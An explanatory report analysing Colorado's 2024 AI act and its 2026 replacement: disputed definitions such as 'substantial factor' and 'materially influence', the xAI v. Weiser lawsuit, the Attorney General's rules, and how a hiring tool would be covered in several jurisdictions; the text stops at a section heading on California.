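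The word "substantial" suggests that a factor must carry a lot of weight, but neither part of Colorado's definition measured weight. A score worth 5% of the total can change the result in a close case, so it is capable of altering the outcome. An employer that gives a score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% is not covered by New York City's law, but it would clearly have been covered by Colorado's.

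The two parts were also ambiguous, because "includes" could introduce either examples of the first part or additions to it. For example, a landlord who rejects everyone whose income is below a fixed amount might reject one of these applicants and cite both the low income and a recommendation from screening software. The recommendation could not have changed the outcome, so it fails the first part, but the landlord used it as a basis for the decision, so it meets the second. Few companies would have worried about this case, because the definition was fairly clear and very broad for an ordinary recruiter or lender.

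The drafters tried to narrow the high-risk category by listing 18 excluded technologies, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets. The exclusion applied "unless" the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. But a system had to meet that same test to be high-risk, so the list excluded only tools that the act did not cover anyway. At most, a court might have read the list as a sign that such tools usually fall outside the act. A separate exclusion for systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task" had no such clause, so it could exclude systems that would otherwise be high-risk, although the act did not define the phrase.

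The act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that comes from using an AI system and puts people at a disadvantage because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" can be read two ways. If it means unlawful under other statutes, the act created no new kind of discrimination, only a duty to guard against existing kinds. If the act itself made such results unlawful, companies would have had to answer for unequal outcomes even where other laws forbid only intentional bias. The first reading is more natural, but many of the act's opponents argued as if the second were correct.

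The definition also excluded using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", but the act did not specify which historical discrimination qualified.

"Reasonable care" is an old standard from negligence law, where courts ask what a careful person would have done. Courts had no established practice for applying it to bias in software, and the act did not specify how much testing was enough or how large a gap between groups was too large. However, companies that met the act's specific duties and followed the Attorney General's rules received a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care.

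Much therefore depended on the Attorney General's rules, which the act allowed but did not require. It listed six topics for them, including notices, impact assessments and the presumption itself, but not definitions. A general power to write rules "as necessary" might have allowed the Attorney General to define "substantial factor", but a company could have challenged that. New York City's department settled a similar phrase by rule. Colorado had no final rules by late April 2026, two months before the act was due to start.

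### Objections in the first month

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. It passed on 8 May, the last scheduled day of the session, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto his state's version, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to set up a task force instead. He went ahead, stressing that the Attorney General's office would have more than a year to take comments and write rules, so he was already counting on rulemaking to fill in the details.

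The day before Polis signed the act, the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote to him that many of the act's requirements were "vague and very broad", according to The Colorado Sun (2024), and that nobody understood how they would work in practice. It also argued that the definition of AI could describe all software. This was exaggerated, but not wildly, because the act covered any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs.

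Consumer advocates had different complaints. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Sun that enforcement was weak, that the small-business exemption was too broad and that companies could hide too much as trade secrets. He wanted a stronger act, so clearer wording alone would not have satisfied him.

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state laws that would deter competition. xAI quotes his objection that laws against discrimination usually target intent, while this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He asked legislators to "reexamine" that idea, and according to JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, he told industry and other interested groups to "fine-tune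 the provisions" before 2026. Either change would have meant rewriting definitions, but the passages that reporters and lawyers quoted from the letter contain no direct request for clearer ones. His objection to "algorithmic discrimination" was about what the term covered, regardless of its clarity.

On 13 June, less than four weeks later, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised in an open letter to revise the act. They wrote that an "overly broad definition of AI", together with the disclosure duties, could impose prohibitive costs on Colorado businesses. They planned to limit the definition to the riskiest systems, and to focus on developers instead of small companies that use other people's software. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact, and to have consumers appeal to the Attorney General. Only the first change concerned a definition, and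 it was meant to narrow the act.

The letter also gave companies less reason to prepare, because the act's sponsor, its enforcer and the governor had all announced that the text would change and that they were open to delay. A company that spent money in 2024 on complying with the existing wording might well have wasted it.

### The task force sorts the disputes

The legislature's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, chaired by Rodriguez, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Its members included legislators, academics, consumer advocates and people from the technology industry. Its *Report and Recommendations*, published in February 2025, sorted the changes people had asked for by how close the two sides were to agreeing, but did not propose new wording.

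| State of the negotiations | Examples |
|---|---|
| Apparent consensus on the problem and the solution | A "handful" of minor changes, which the report does not name |
| Agreement that the concern is valid, but not on the details; more time would help | "Consequential decision"; the list of exemptions; the documents developers give deployers; the timing of impact assessments |
| Agreement likely to depend on changes elsewhere in the act | "Algorithmic discrimination"; "intentional and substantial modification"; reports to the Attorney General; risk-management programmes |
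| Firm disagreement | "Substantial factor"; the duty of care; the small-business exemption; a chance to correct violations before enforcement; trade secrets; the right to appeal; the Attorney General's rulemaking power |

The problem with the term "consequential decision" was almost entirely one of drafting. Both sides accepted that companies needed a more specific list of decisions, as long as it did not leave out uses that significantly affect people. Writing that list would have taken some work, but neither side would have had to give up much.

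"Substantial factor" was different because it helped determine which technologies the act covered, as the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force noted. Drafters could easily have made the term precise, for example by covering any score that counts for more than a quarter of a decision, but industry and consumer groups would then have argued about the figure. In December 2024, BSA (2024), a software industry group, proposed covering systems based on whether their intended purpose was to make a consequential decision. This wording is not obviously clearer, since someone would have to establish the purpose, but it would probably have excluded many tools built only to advise.

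The dispute about "algorithmic discrimination" was partly about wording and partly about its consequences. The task force thought agreement on the definition might depend on what developers and deployers had to do to prevent discrimination, and on how the state would enforce those duties. A company can accept a broad definition if it only has to publish a statement about the risk, but it will contest the wording if it faces penalties for failing to prevent the harm.

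The task force's categories are rough. Its members included people from the groups in dispute, so "firm disagreement" may partly reflect bargaining positions. Still, of the four terms above, it listed only "consequential decision" as a problem that more time alone could solve.

### Failed amendments, a delay and a replacement

The legislature took up amendments late in its 2025 session. At the end of April, Colorado Politics (2025) reported on a bill to change the act, but the bill failed. On 5 May Polis, Weiser, a US senator, two US representatives and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027, but the legislature did not agree.

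In August Weiser said the act was "really problematic" and needed fixing, and Polis called a special session. One bill proposed there, the Colorado General Assembly's *Clarifying Anti-Discrimination Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), would have repealed the act and declared that the state's existing discrimination laws apply when a company uses AI. This would have removed all the disputed definitions without settling what any of them meant. Another bill, according to xAI, would have replaced most of the act with a lighter transparency law. Legislators passed only the new start date of 30 June 2026.

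Unclear wording does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because the legislature could have passed the changes that were nearly agreed and kept arguing about the rest. It had known since February 2025 that both sides wanted a better definition of "consequential decision", but it didn't enact one. There may have been too little time. Companies hoping for repeal may also have seen little reason to help improve the act, and consumer groups may not have wanted to reopen the text without getting something in return.

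A working group that Polis convened in October 2025 published a draft on 17 March 2026. xAI describes the draft as removing the requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrowing what developers had to disclose. Without the mitigation requirement, legislators would no longer have needed to agree on what "reasonable care" meant.

No legislator had introduced the draft by 9 April 2026, but the legislature then passed Senate Bill 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 act, was among the sponsors. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. It replaced "substantial factor" with a new reliance test, "materially influence".

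### X.AI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026, while the legislature was still considering what to do, xAI sued Weiser in the federal court in Denver, asking it to declare the 2024 act unconstitutional and block its enforcement. xAI makes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot and model that companies can build into their own products.

Only one of the lawsuit's six claims is about unclear wording. The others are that the act:

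- restricts and compels speech, because developers make editorial choices when they train a model and the act would force them to make different ones;
- regulates business outside Colorado and burdens interstate commerce, since it applies whenever a system affects a Colorado resident, wherever that person is;
- violates equal protection by allowing differential treatment that promotes diversity while forbidding other kinds.

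The vagueness claim takes up less than four of the 75 pages in xAI's complaint. xAI calls the diversity exception the act's "most obvious constitutional defect", which suggests that vagueness was not the company's main concern.

Some of the vagueness arguments are good. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. It also asks what makes a report of discrimination "credible", since a developer had to notify the Attorney General within 90 days of receiving a credible report. The act did not make clear whether one angry email from a customer would count.

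The argument about "substantial factor" is weaker. xAI claims that the definition is "so amorphous it encompasses virtually all uses of AI systems", but companies would know that such a definition covers them, so this is an objection to breadth more than to a lack of fair notice. The complaint that "reasonable care" is undefined is also weak, because courts have applied that standard for generations, although not to software. xAI's other ground for vagueness, arbitrary enforcement, is stronger, because the Attorney General alone could write the rules and decide whom to pursue, and a definition that covers nearly every use leaves an enforcer a lot of choice.

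The act's penalties were civil, so xAI relies on the stricter vagueness standard for laws that affect speech. Its claim depends partly on persuading the court that training Grok is speech and that the act restricts that speech.

The lawsuit also shows a problem with applying the act to general-purpose models, because whether a system was high-risk depended on how it was used, which the developer might not control. xAI says Grok qualified because customers use it in consequential decisions. Its consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people, but its business terms do not expressly forbid them. The act required developers to guard against risks from "intended and contracted uses". A ban in the terms of service might have excluded such decisions from that duty, but the act left this unclear.

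#### The Justice Department joins

The US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and the court agreed the same day. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Its announcement did not mention vagueness, but this does not show that the department found the act clear, because it joined under a federal statute that gives it a right to intervene in equal protection cases.

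The department's claim, however, depends on the disputed word "unlawful." According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that deployers would feel pressure to adjust their systems to eliminate disparities even though no court had found those disparities unlawful. This argument is strongest if the act created its own ban on unequal results. If "unlawful" referred only to results that other laws already prohibited, the act required much less, and the argument is somewhat weaker. A judge would probably have had to choose between these readings before ruling on the claim.

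Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block suggest in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department's intervention could signal a new effort to preempt state AI laws through litigation, which the administration had previewed the year before.

#### The order of 27 April

The court has not ruled on any of these arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces the order, which has three main effects:

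1. The Attorney General may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming motion for a preliminary injunction. This covers the 2024 act and any law replacing or amending it that the legislature passed in the same session.
2. xAI must file that motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after the state finally adopts rules under the 2024 act or its replacement.
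3. All other deadlines in the case wait until the court has ruled on the motion.

Weiser agreed to the pause, so we can learn little from it about whether the act was constitutional. The judge reasoned that a pause would save the parties money, would not harm xAI and was in the public interest.

The order's ban on enforcement is not limited to xAI, so as worded it protects every company. The ban also depends on when a violation occurs. Read literally, it prevents the Attorney General from pursuing violations from the protected period even after that period ends.

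The order therefore also covers Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the Attorney General adopted final rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file its motion, and the court would then need time to decide it. When the new law takes effect, companies will almost certainly have legal duties that the state cannot enforce for a time, as New York City's employers did in early 2023.

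As of 16 November 2026, the only new activity on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October. xAI had not filed its motion. When it does, it will have to challenge the wording of the new law, because the definitions it attacked in April no longer exist. No court ever interpreted the 2024 text, so a state that copies "substantial factor" from it will have no Colorado ruling on what the phrase means.

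### How much the wording mattered

Unclear wording was part of the reason, mostly because it added to the cost of complying. A company that could not tell whether the Act covered a tool had to choose between paying for assessments it might not need and risking a $20,000 penalty per violation. But much of the cost came from clear provisions, such as those requiring yearly impact assessments, individual notices and appeals, and companies objected to these because they would be expensive.

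Governor Polis signed a bill that he wanted to change, and its start date was almost two years away, so there was time to reopen it. Connecticut's retreat left Colorado as the only state with such a law, which made it easier for companies to argue that they would go elsewhere. The governor was unwilling to defend the act and the Attorney General did not think it workable, so its supporters had to argue for it again every few months.

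Federal pressure came too late to explain the Colorado act's early trouble. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 criticised the act by name and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By then the legislature had postponed the act, and Polis's working group was already meeting. The group published its replacement draft three weeks before xAI sued. The end of the session and the approaching start date hurried legislators in April and May, and the lawsuit and the Justice Department's intervention may have too. Legislators still chose to replace the act after the order of 27 April had stopped its enforcement.

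Federal opposition continued after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new proposal from the administration specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had repealed it.

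## When does an automated tool "materially influence" a decision in Colorado?

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act no longer requires companies to assess a system's impact, adopt a risk-management policy or report risks of discrimination to the Attorney General, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. A company that uses a covered tool must still announce it, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and let the person correct factual errors in the data. In some cases it must also have a human reconsider the decision. These duties apply to nonprofits and to companies of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, but only when the tool "materially influences" a consequential decision.

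The Attorney General adopted rules on the phrase "materially influence" on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The state will presume that a score influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the score before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker also properly considered other information. Regulators had published two competing definitions in August and a revised draft in October.

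### Two conditions in the statute

Senate Bill 26-189 sets two conditions for material influence, and a tool has to meet both. In the wording that the Colorado Department of Law quotes in its August notice:

1. The tool's output "is a non-de minimis factor that is used in making" the decision.
2. The output "affects the outcome", "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision.

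Lawyers use the Latin term *de minimis* for something too small to matter. Suppose a software score makes up 30% of a lender's total score for an application, but the applicant does so badly on everything else that a perfect software score would not have helped. The software score is too large a factor to be de minimis, yet it did not change the result. Now suppose a software score makes up 2% of a landlord's total, and two applicants are otherwise tied. The software score determines who gets the flat, although the landlord could argue that a 2% factor is de minimis.

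The phrase "affects the outcome" has two distinct readings. On the broad reading, ranking and scoring are examples of affecting an outcome, so any tool that scores a person meets the condition. On the narrow reading, the score must have changed the result. The words about "how" someone makes the decision support the broad reading, because a ranking can change the order in which a recruiter reads applications without changing who gets the job. "Affects the outcome", taken alone, supports the narrow reading. The 2024 act had a similar problem with the word "includes".

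The legislature seems to have expected the phrase to cause trouble, because it gave the Attorney General specific power to clarify it through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". This power is optional, but the Attorney General must write rules on disclosures after adverse decisions and on consumers' rights, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. Many commenters urged the office to use the optional power before the first draft came out. One of them, the technology trade association CCIA (2026), wanted rules that would tighten the threshold and set clear presumptions. It complained that "non-de minimis" was a much lower bar than the one in California's rules.

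### Which tools the law excludes

The law, as Proskauer quotes it, defines automated decision-making technology as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. A tool that only assists a decision can therefore meet the definition.

Exclusions narrow the law's reach somewhat. The law excludes calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and certain spreadsheets. The law firm Seyfarth also lists scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising, search and content moderation among the excluded functions. The advertising exclusion seems to settle whether the law covers software that chooses who sees a job advertisement, which the 2024 act left open.

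The new law is also clearer about small differences in price. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers a decision about price or other terms only if it would probably restrict, delay or "effectively deny" a person's access to the job, home or service, or otherwise fundamentally change that access. Software that adds $3 to a monthly rent would almost certainly not have that effect.

For recruiters, the most useful exclusion is for tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information". A program that condenses a CV to "nine years in nursing, licence expired" probably qualifies, but it probably wouldn't if it added "seems unreliable", because the August draft treated any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, and inferences can trigger the presumption of material influence. The draft did not address how a purely factual summary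 can also sway a reader by what it leaves out.

The exclusion requires that the information be for "human review of administrative processing", but the legislature may have meant "or" instead of "of". As written, the exclusion arguably covers only tools that help someone check administrative work, and not a CV summarizer. Seyfarth reads it as excluding summarization and translation in general, which is the sensible reading. The department copied the phrase unchanged into its August notice.

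Another exclusion repeats a mistake from the 2024 act by exempting processes the law would not cover anyway. Mondaq lists it as an exclusion for routine academic administration and student support "that do not materially influence a consequential decision".

### The two standards of August 2026

The August notice asked the public to choose between two meanings of "de minimis factor".

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. The draft adds that a factor does not become de minimis just because others mattered more. Regulators would consider whether the decision-maker reviewed the output before deciding, saw the primary evidence, and exercised judgment independent of the output, and whether the decision matched the output.

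Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor" in the decision. This may be the case if other factors, independent of the tool, "played a significantly larger role". Regulators would consider how much other information the decision-maker reviewed and analysed, whether that information was consistent with the outcome, and whether the decision-maker had the knowledge and authority to decide based on it.

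The difference is easiest to see with numbers, though neither standard uses any.

| How the decision-maker uses the score | De minimis under Standard 1? | De minimis under Standard 2? |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone decides | No | No |
| The score counts for 45% and an interview for 55% | No | Probably not, since 55% is not much larger |
| The score counts for 20% and an interview for 80% | No | Probably |
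| The score counts for 30% and seven other criteria for 10% each | No | Unclear |
| The score counts for 2% and breaks a tie | Probably not, because it decided the outcome | Probably |

The fourth row is unclear because Standard 2 does not specify whether to compare the score with each of the other factors or with all of them combined. The score has three times the weight of any other criterion, but the others add up to 70%. The plural "factors" suggests combining them. That would avoid a loophole in New York City's rule, which lets an employer escape the law by merging several criteria into one. But it would also let an employer treat the heaviest single factor in a decision as too small to count.

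Standard 2 also brings back "substantial factor", the phrase that the legislature had repealed three months earlier, but without the old definition, which was broad enough to cover a score worth 5% of a decision. "Substantial" therefore has its ordinary meaning, and a 5% score almost certainly would not qualify.

Standard 2 is hard to reconcile with the statute. A factor can be more than trivial without being substantial, such as a score worth 20% of a decision, and the ordinary meaning of "non-de minimis" would include it. The Attorney General may "clarify" how the phrase applies, but it's debatable whether changing "not trivial" to "substantial" is a clarification. A court could also reason that legislators dropped "substantial factor" on purpose. But companies have little reason to challenge a definition that helps them, so a challenge would probably have to come from consumer advocates.

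### How the presumption works

Both August standards contained the same presumption. A reader can apply it as four steps:

1. **The output is of the right kind.** It narrows the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or other inference.
2. **It concerns the person.** A forecast that a shop needs three more staff affects everyone who applies there but concerns none of them. A score for one applicant does.
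3. **It reached the decision.** The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the process, or someone used it to screen the information that the decision-maker saw.
4. **It matches the outcome.** The decision was "consistent with" the output.

The fourth step is easy to apply to a recommendation such as "reject" but harder to apply to a bare number. If software gives an applicant 62 out of 100 and the employer has no cut-off, either hiring or rejecting the applicant is consistent with the score. Ranks have the same problem. An employer with one vacancy can reject the third-ranked applicant without departing from the ranking. Hiring that applicant would depart from it only if the ranking amounted to advice to hire whoever came first.

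If all four steps are met, the employer can still rebut the presumption. The two standards accepted different evidence.

| Evidence that the August notice lists | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available | Yes | No |
| The decision-maker did not view the output | Yes | No |
| The decision went against the output | Yes | No |
| Another documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade average, settled the matter | Yes | No |
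| The decision-maker reviewed substantial other information, and it supported the outcome | No | Yes |
| The decision-maker had the authority and the subject knowledge to decide | No | Yes |

Both lists were open-ended, and Standard 1 also accepted "other persuasive evidence" of independent judgment. Two of its items were nearly redundant. A decision that went against the output would fail the fourth step, so there would be no presumption to rebut. The same is true if the decision-maker did not view the output, unless someone had used it for screening.

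Most of the evidence under Standard 1 concerns whether the output could have swayed the decision-maker at all. The evidence under Standard 2 concerns whether the decision-maker was competent and did the work, but a competent and hard-working recruiter can still follow a score.

### The October draft and the adopted rules

The department had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September but released it on 6 October, 20 days before the hearing. The draft adopted Standard 2. According to Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it kept the presumption for an output that concerns the person, that the decision-maker reviewed and that fits the outcome. It changed the evidence that could rebut the presumption, recognizing consistently applied hard cut-offs, which had appeared only in Standard 1, as well as independent review of substantial information and "other contemporaneous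 evidence".

The adopted rules seem to go further in two ways. First, the earlier text referred to the decision-maker, but the trigger Staney quotes is that the output was "reviewed by the Deployer", meaning the employer. An employer is usually an organization, so a glance by anyone in its personnel department might be enough to meet the trigger.

The other change is that a match between output and outcome no longer appears to be a condition. The rules contain a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the score "was seen by the decision maker during the decision", whatever the manager then decided. A decision that "was not consistent with the ADMT output" is now evidence that an employer can use in rebuttal. (August's Standard 1 listed it there as well as requiring a match, so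 the point is not certain.)

In the same example, the manager can probably rebut the presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". The rebuttal fails if the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information. The list of evidence mostly follows Standard 2, but adds that the decision-maker must have "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. This addition is sensible because even a recruiter with authority and expertise can do little reviewing in forty seconds per CV.

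These rules nearly settle the most common case. Suppose software ranks 300 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top twenty applications and interviews five people. The employer may be able to rebut the presumption for the fifteen applicants the recruiter rejected after reading their applications, if it kept some record of the reading. But nobody reviewed the other 280 applications, and the ranking plainly affected the outcome, so the law almost certainly covers those rejections. The employer owes those 280 people an explanation, even if it can show that a human chose the five.

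Staffing agencies are a harder case. In August the department asked who should be responsible when an agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. If the agency reviews the scores and passes on three names, the employer may never see a score. The August presumption would have covered this, because the agency used the scores to screen what the employer saw. A trigger based on review "by the Deployer" is hard to apply here without first deciding which company is the deployer. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, defined "deploy" as using a covered tool in a way that materially influences a consequential decision, which could describe the agency, the employer or both.

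### A reviewer who agrees with the score

Business and consumer groups criticized the rules from opposite sides. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, filed in September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that agreement between a tool and a person does not establish that the tool influenced the person. Crenshaw repeated the point in October about the revised draft, under which a trained reviewer who independently reached the tool's conclusion would fall under the presumption by design. The Chamber argued that this "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and removes the incentive for human review. It wanted the department to strike the condition about matching outcomes and decide cases on factors such as the reviewer's authority and independent work.

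In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use parts of them to evade responsibility. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing on 26 October that deployers could do this with "many of the draft rules". The objection applies particularly well to the rebuttal evidence in Standard 2.

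Suppose two recruiters read the same candidate's CV, see a score of 82 and invite the candidate to an interview. One had already decided from the CV, while the other was undecided until the score appeared. The score influenced only the second recruiter, but the presumption applies to both, so the Chamber is right that it catches people who made up their own minds. The Standard 2 evidence also clears both, because each read substantial information, had the authority and knowledge to decide, and made a decision that the CV supported. EPIC's worry is therefore justified too, because a borderline CV will support almost any decision.

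Some arithmetic shows how strong the Chamber's point is. Suppose each applicant is either suitable or not, and that a tool and a recruiter each judge correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. With no influence at all, they will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

So a rule based on agreement would wrongly flag 680 of every 1,000 decisions in which the score had no effect. That number rises as the tool and the recruiter become more accurate, reaching 905 if both are right 95% of the time.

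But a presumption decides who has to produce evidence, and does not treat agreement as proof. The employer, unlike the applicant, has the recruiter's notes, the software's logs and access to the recruiter. Without the presumption, the Attorney General would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. The Chamber's claim about incentives also seems wrong, at least for the rules as adopted. A genuine review of other information is the main way to rebut the presumption, so employers have more reason to do one and to write it down.

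The Chamber's proposal may have led to a broader rule than the one it complained about. It asked the department to strike the matching condition and replace the whole presumption with a list of factors. If the department dropped only the condition, the presumption now applies even when a recruiter overrules the tool. That should do employers little harm, because their records of the score and the decision would clearly show the mismatch.

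EPIC's objection is harder to answer. Of the evidence on the two August lists, only a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output, listed under Standard 1, separates the two recruiters. The October draft's "contemporaneous evidence" might include such a record. But recruiters use these tools to save time, and reviewing 300 applications before opening the ranking saves none, so the best proof of independence is mostly available to employers who have little use for the tool.

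Employers could also test for influence statistically by hiding the score from recruiters for a random sample of applications. If recruiters agreed with the tool 68% of the time without seeing its scores and 90% of the time with them, the scores would be changing at least a fifth of decisions. The statute's reference to "objective indicators" seems to leave room for this kind of test, and the Chamber itself asked for objective indicators of human involvement. Neither August standard included such a test.

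### Time to comply

Companies also wanted more time to comply. In September AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade group, warned that businesses could have two months or less between the final rules and the start date, and they ended up with 43 days. US lenders already have to send a federal notice when they turn someone down, and AFSA thought the easiest approach was to attach a separate Colorado disclosure to it. That would still require drafting the disclosure, building it into loan systems, coordinating with outside companies and training staff. Human review would take longer to set up, since it needs qualified reviewers with access to the primary evidence. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries made the same complaint at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

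The department responded in the cover letter to the October draft by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted a firmer commitment, either a start date for the rules' duties at least twelve months after publication, a grace period, or staged dates. If the department lacked the power to grant these, the Chamber wanted it to say so on the record and write the promise into the rules. It also wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones, so that isolated errors would not count.

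The request to put the promise into the rules was reasonable, and the state could easily have agreed to it if the promise was sincere. The request for twelve months is more doubtful. The legislature set the start date, and the department probably couldn't move it. If the department had postponed only the rules, companies would have had to comply with the statute for most of 2027 without an official explanation of what "materially influence" means. New York City's employers were in that position in the first months of 2023.

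Companies have some firmer protection. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and Staney notes that they have 60 days to correct violations. The court order in xAI's lawsuit also blocks enforcement for now and gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the state's rules to file its motion. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the deadline is 17 December, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final.

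## Would the same hiring tool be covered in every jurisdiction?

An employer that recruits in New York City, Denver, Los Angeles and Chicago may well use the same software in all four cities. Suppose it uses a résumé scorer that rates each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter also interviews every applicant, marks a work sample, and combines the results, weighting the résumé score at 40%, the interview at 35% and the work sample at 25%. Later the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%.

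This comparison assumes that the scorer is a machine-learning model that learned how much weight to give each part of a résumé, that applicants live where the job is, and that the employer is big enough for California's privacy rules to apply. Those rules cover only businesses that pass one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

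Now suppose that two people, Ana and Ben, apply for one job.

| | Résumé score | Interview | Work sample | Total at 40/35/25 | Total at 33/34/33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 70 | 78 | 76.6 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | 80 | 72 | 73.4 |

The recruiter preferred Ben on both of the things a human judged, but Ana gets the job under either set of weights because of the software. Ben would win only if the score counted for less than 25%. (That doesn't mean the software is wrong, since it may have noticed something relevant that the recruiter missed.)

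| Law | Does it apply at 40/35/25? | Does it apply at 33/34/33? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | No | The score must outweigh every other criterion |
| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed before it took effect) | Yes | Yes | The score assists the decision and can change it |
| Colorado, 2026 law, Standard 1 (rejected) | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | A third of the total is not trivial |
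| Colorado, 2026 law, Standard 2 (adopted with changes) | Uncertain; presumed yes | Uncertain; presumed yes, with a better case for no | Nobody knows how much larger the other factors must be |
| California, privacy rules | Probably not | Probably not | A human reviews the score and other information |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Yes | Yes | The law has no threshold for how much the score counts |

### New York City and Colorado

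New York City's test is the clearest. At 40% the score outweighs the interview and the work sample, so the employer needs a bias audit. At 33% it doesn't. Ben loses the job to Ana either way, and he would also lose it with weights of 35%, 35% and 30%, which would avoid the audit because a tie doesn't count as outweighing.

Colorado's 2024 act would have covered both versions, because the score can change the result in either. Adjusting the weights would have avoided coverage only if the score counted for so little that it could never break a tie.

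The 2026 law is harder to apply. It covers a tool only if the output is more than a de minimis factor and "affects the outcome". Ben's case easily meets the second condition, since he would not have been rejected without the score. But if "affects the outcome" means that the score must have changed the result, the law applies to Ben's rejection and not to that of a much weaker applicant who would have been rejected anyway.

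The legislature can't have intended to cover a tool only when its score changes a particular person's result. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a company must give notice before it uses a covered tool, and at that point it can't know whose result the score will change. The notice duty only makes sense if scoring people as part of a decision is enough to count as affecting the outcome. A court would probably agree, but none has considered the question.

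The score would have met the first condition under Standard 1, because neither 40% nor 33% is trivial. The result under Standard 2 is much less clear, because it depends on whether other factors played a "significantly larger role". Combined, the interview and work sample count for 60% under the original weights, or 1.5 times as much as the score, and 67% under the new weights, or about twice as much. An employer would therefore have a respectable argument at 33%, and a weaker one at 40%, that the score doesn't meet the condition. If each factor has to be compared separately, though, none plays a significantly larger role than the score under either set of weights.

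The adopted rules give a hiring example in which a manager uses interviews, work samples and AI scores. This example suggests that the employer could rebut the presumption with the recruiter's interview notes and marked work samples.

There are two reasons for doubt. The manager in the example has no fixed formula, but our employer has written down that the score counts for 40%, and it would be awkward to argue later that 40% was insignificant. Also, the August version of Standard 2 listed consistency between the outcome and the other information as rebuttal evidence. Ben's outcome was inconsistent, because his interview and work sample both favoured him. Staney's list of evidence from the adopted text does not include consistency, so this may no longer matter.

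Crenshaw, of the Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to base the presumption itself on the "significantly larger role" test. That would have made the relative weights matter more and helped employers whose scores count for very little, but someone would still have had to decide whether a weight of 60 is significantly larger than one of 40.

### California: what counts as human involvement

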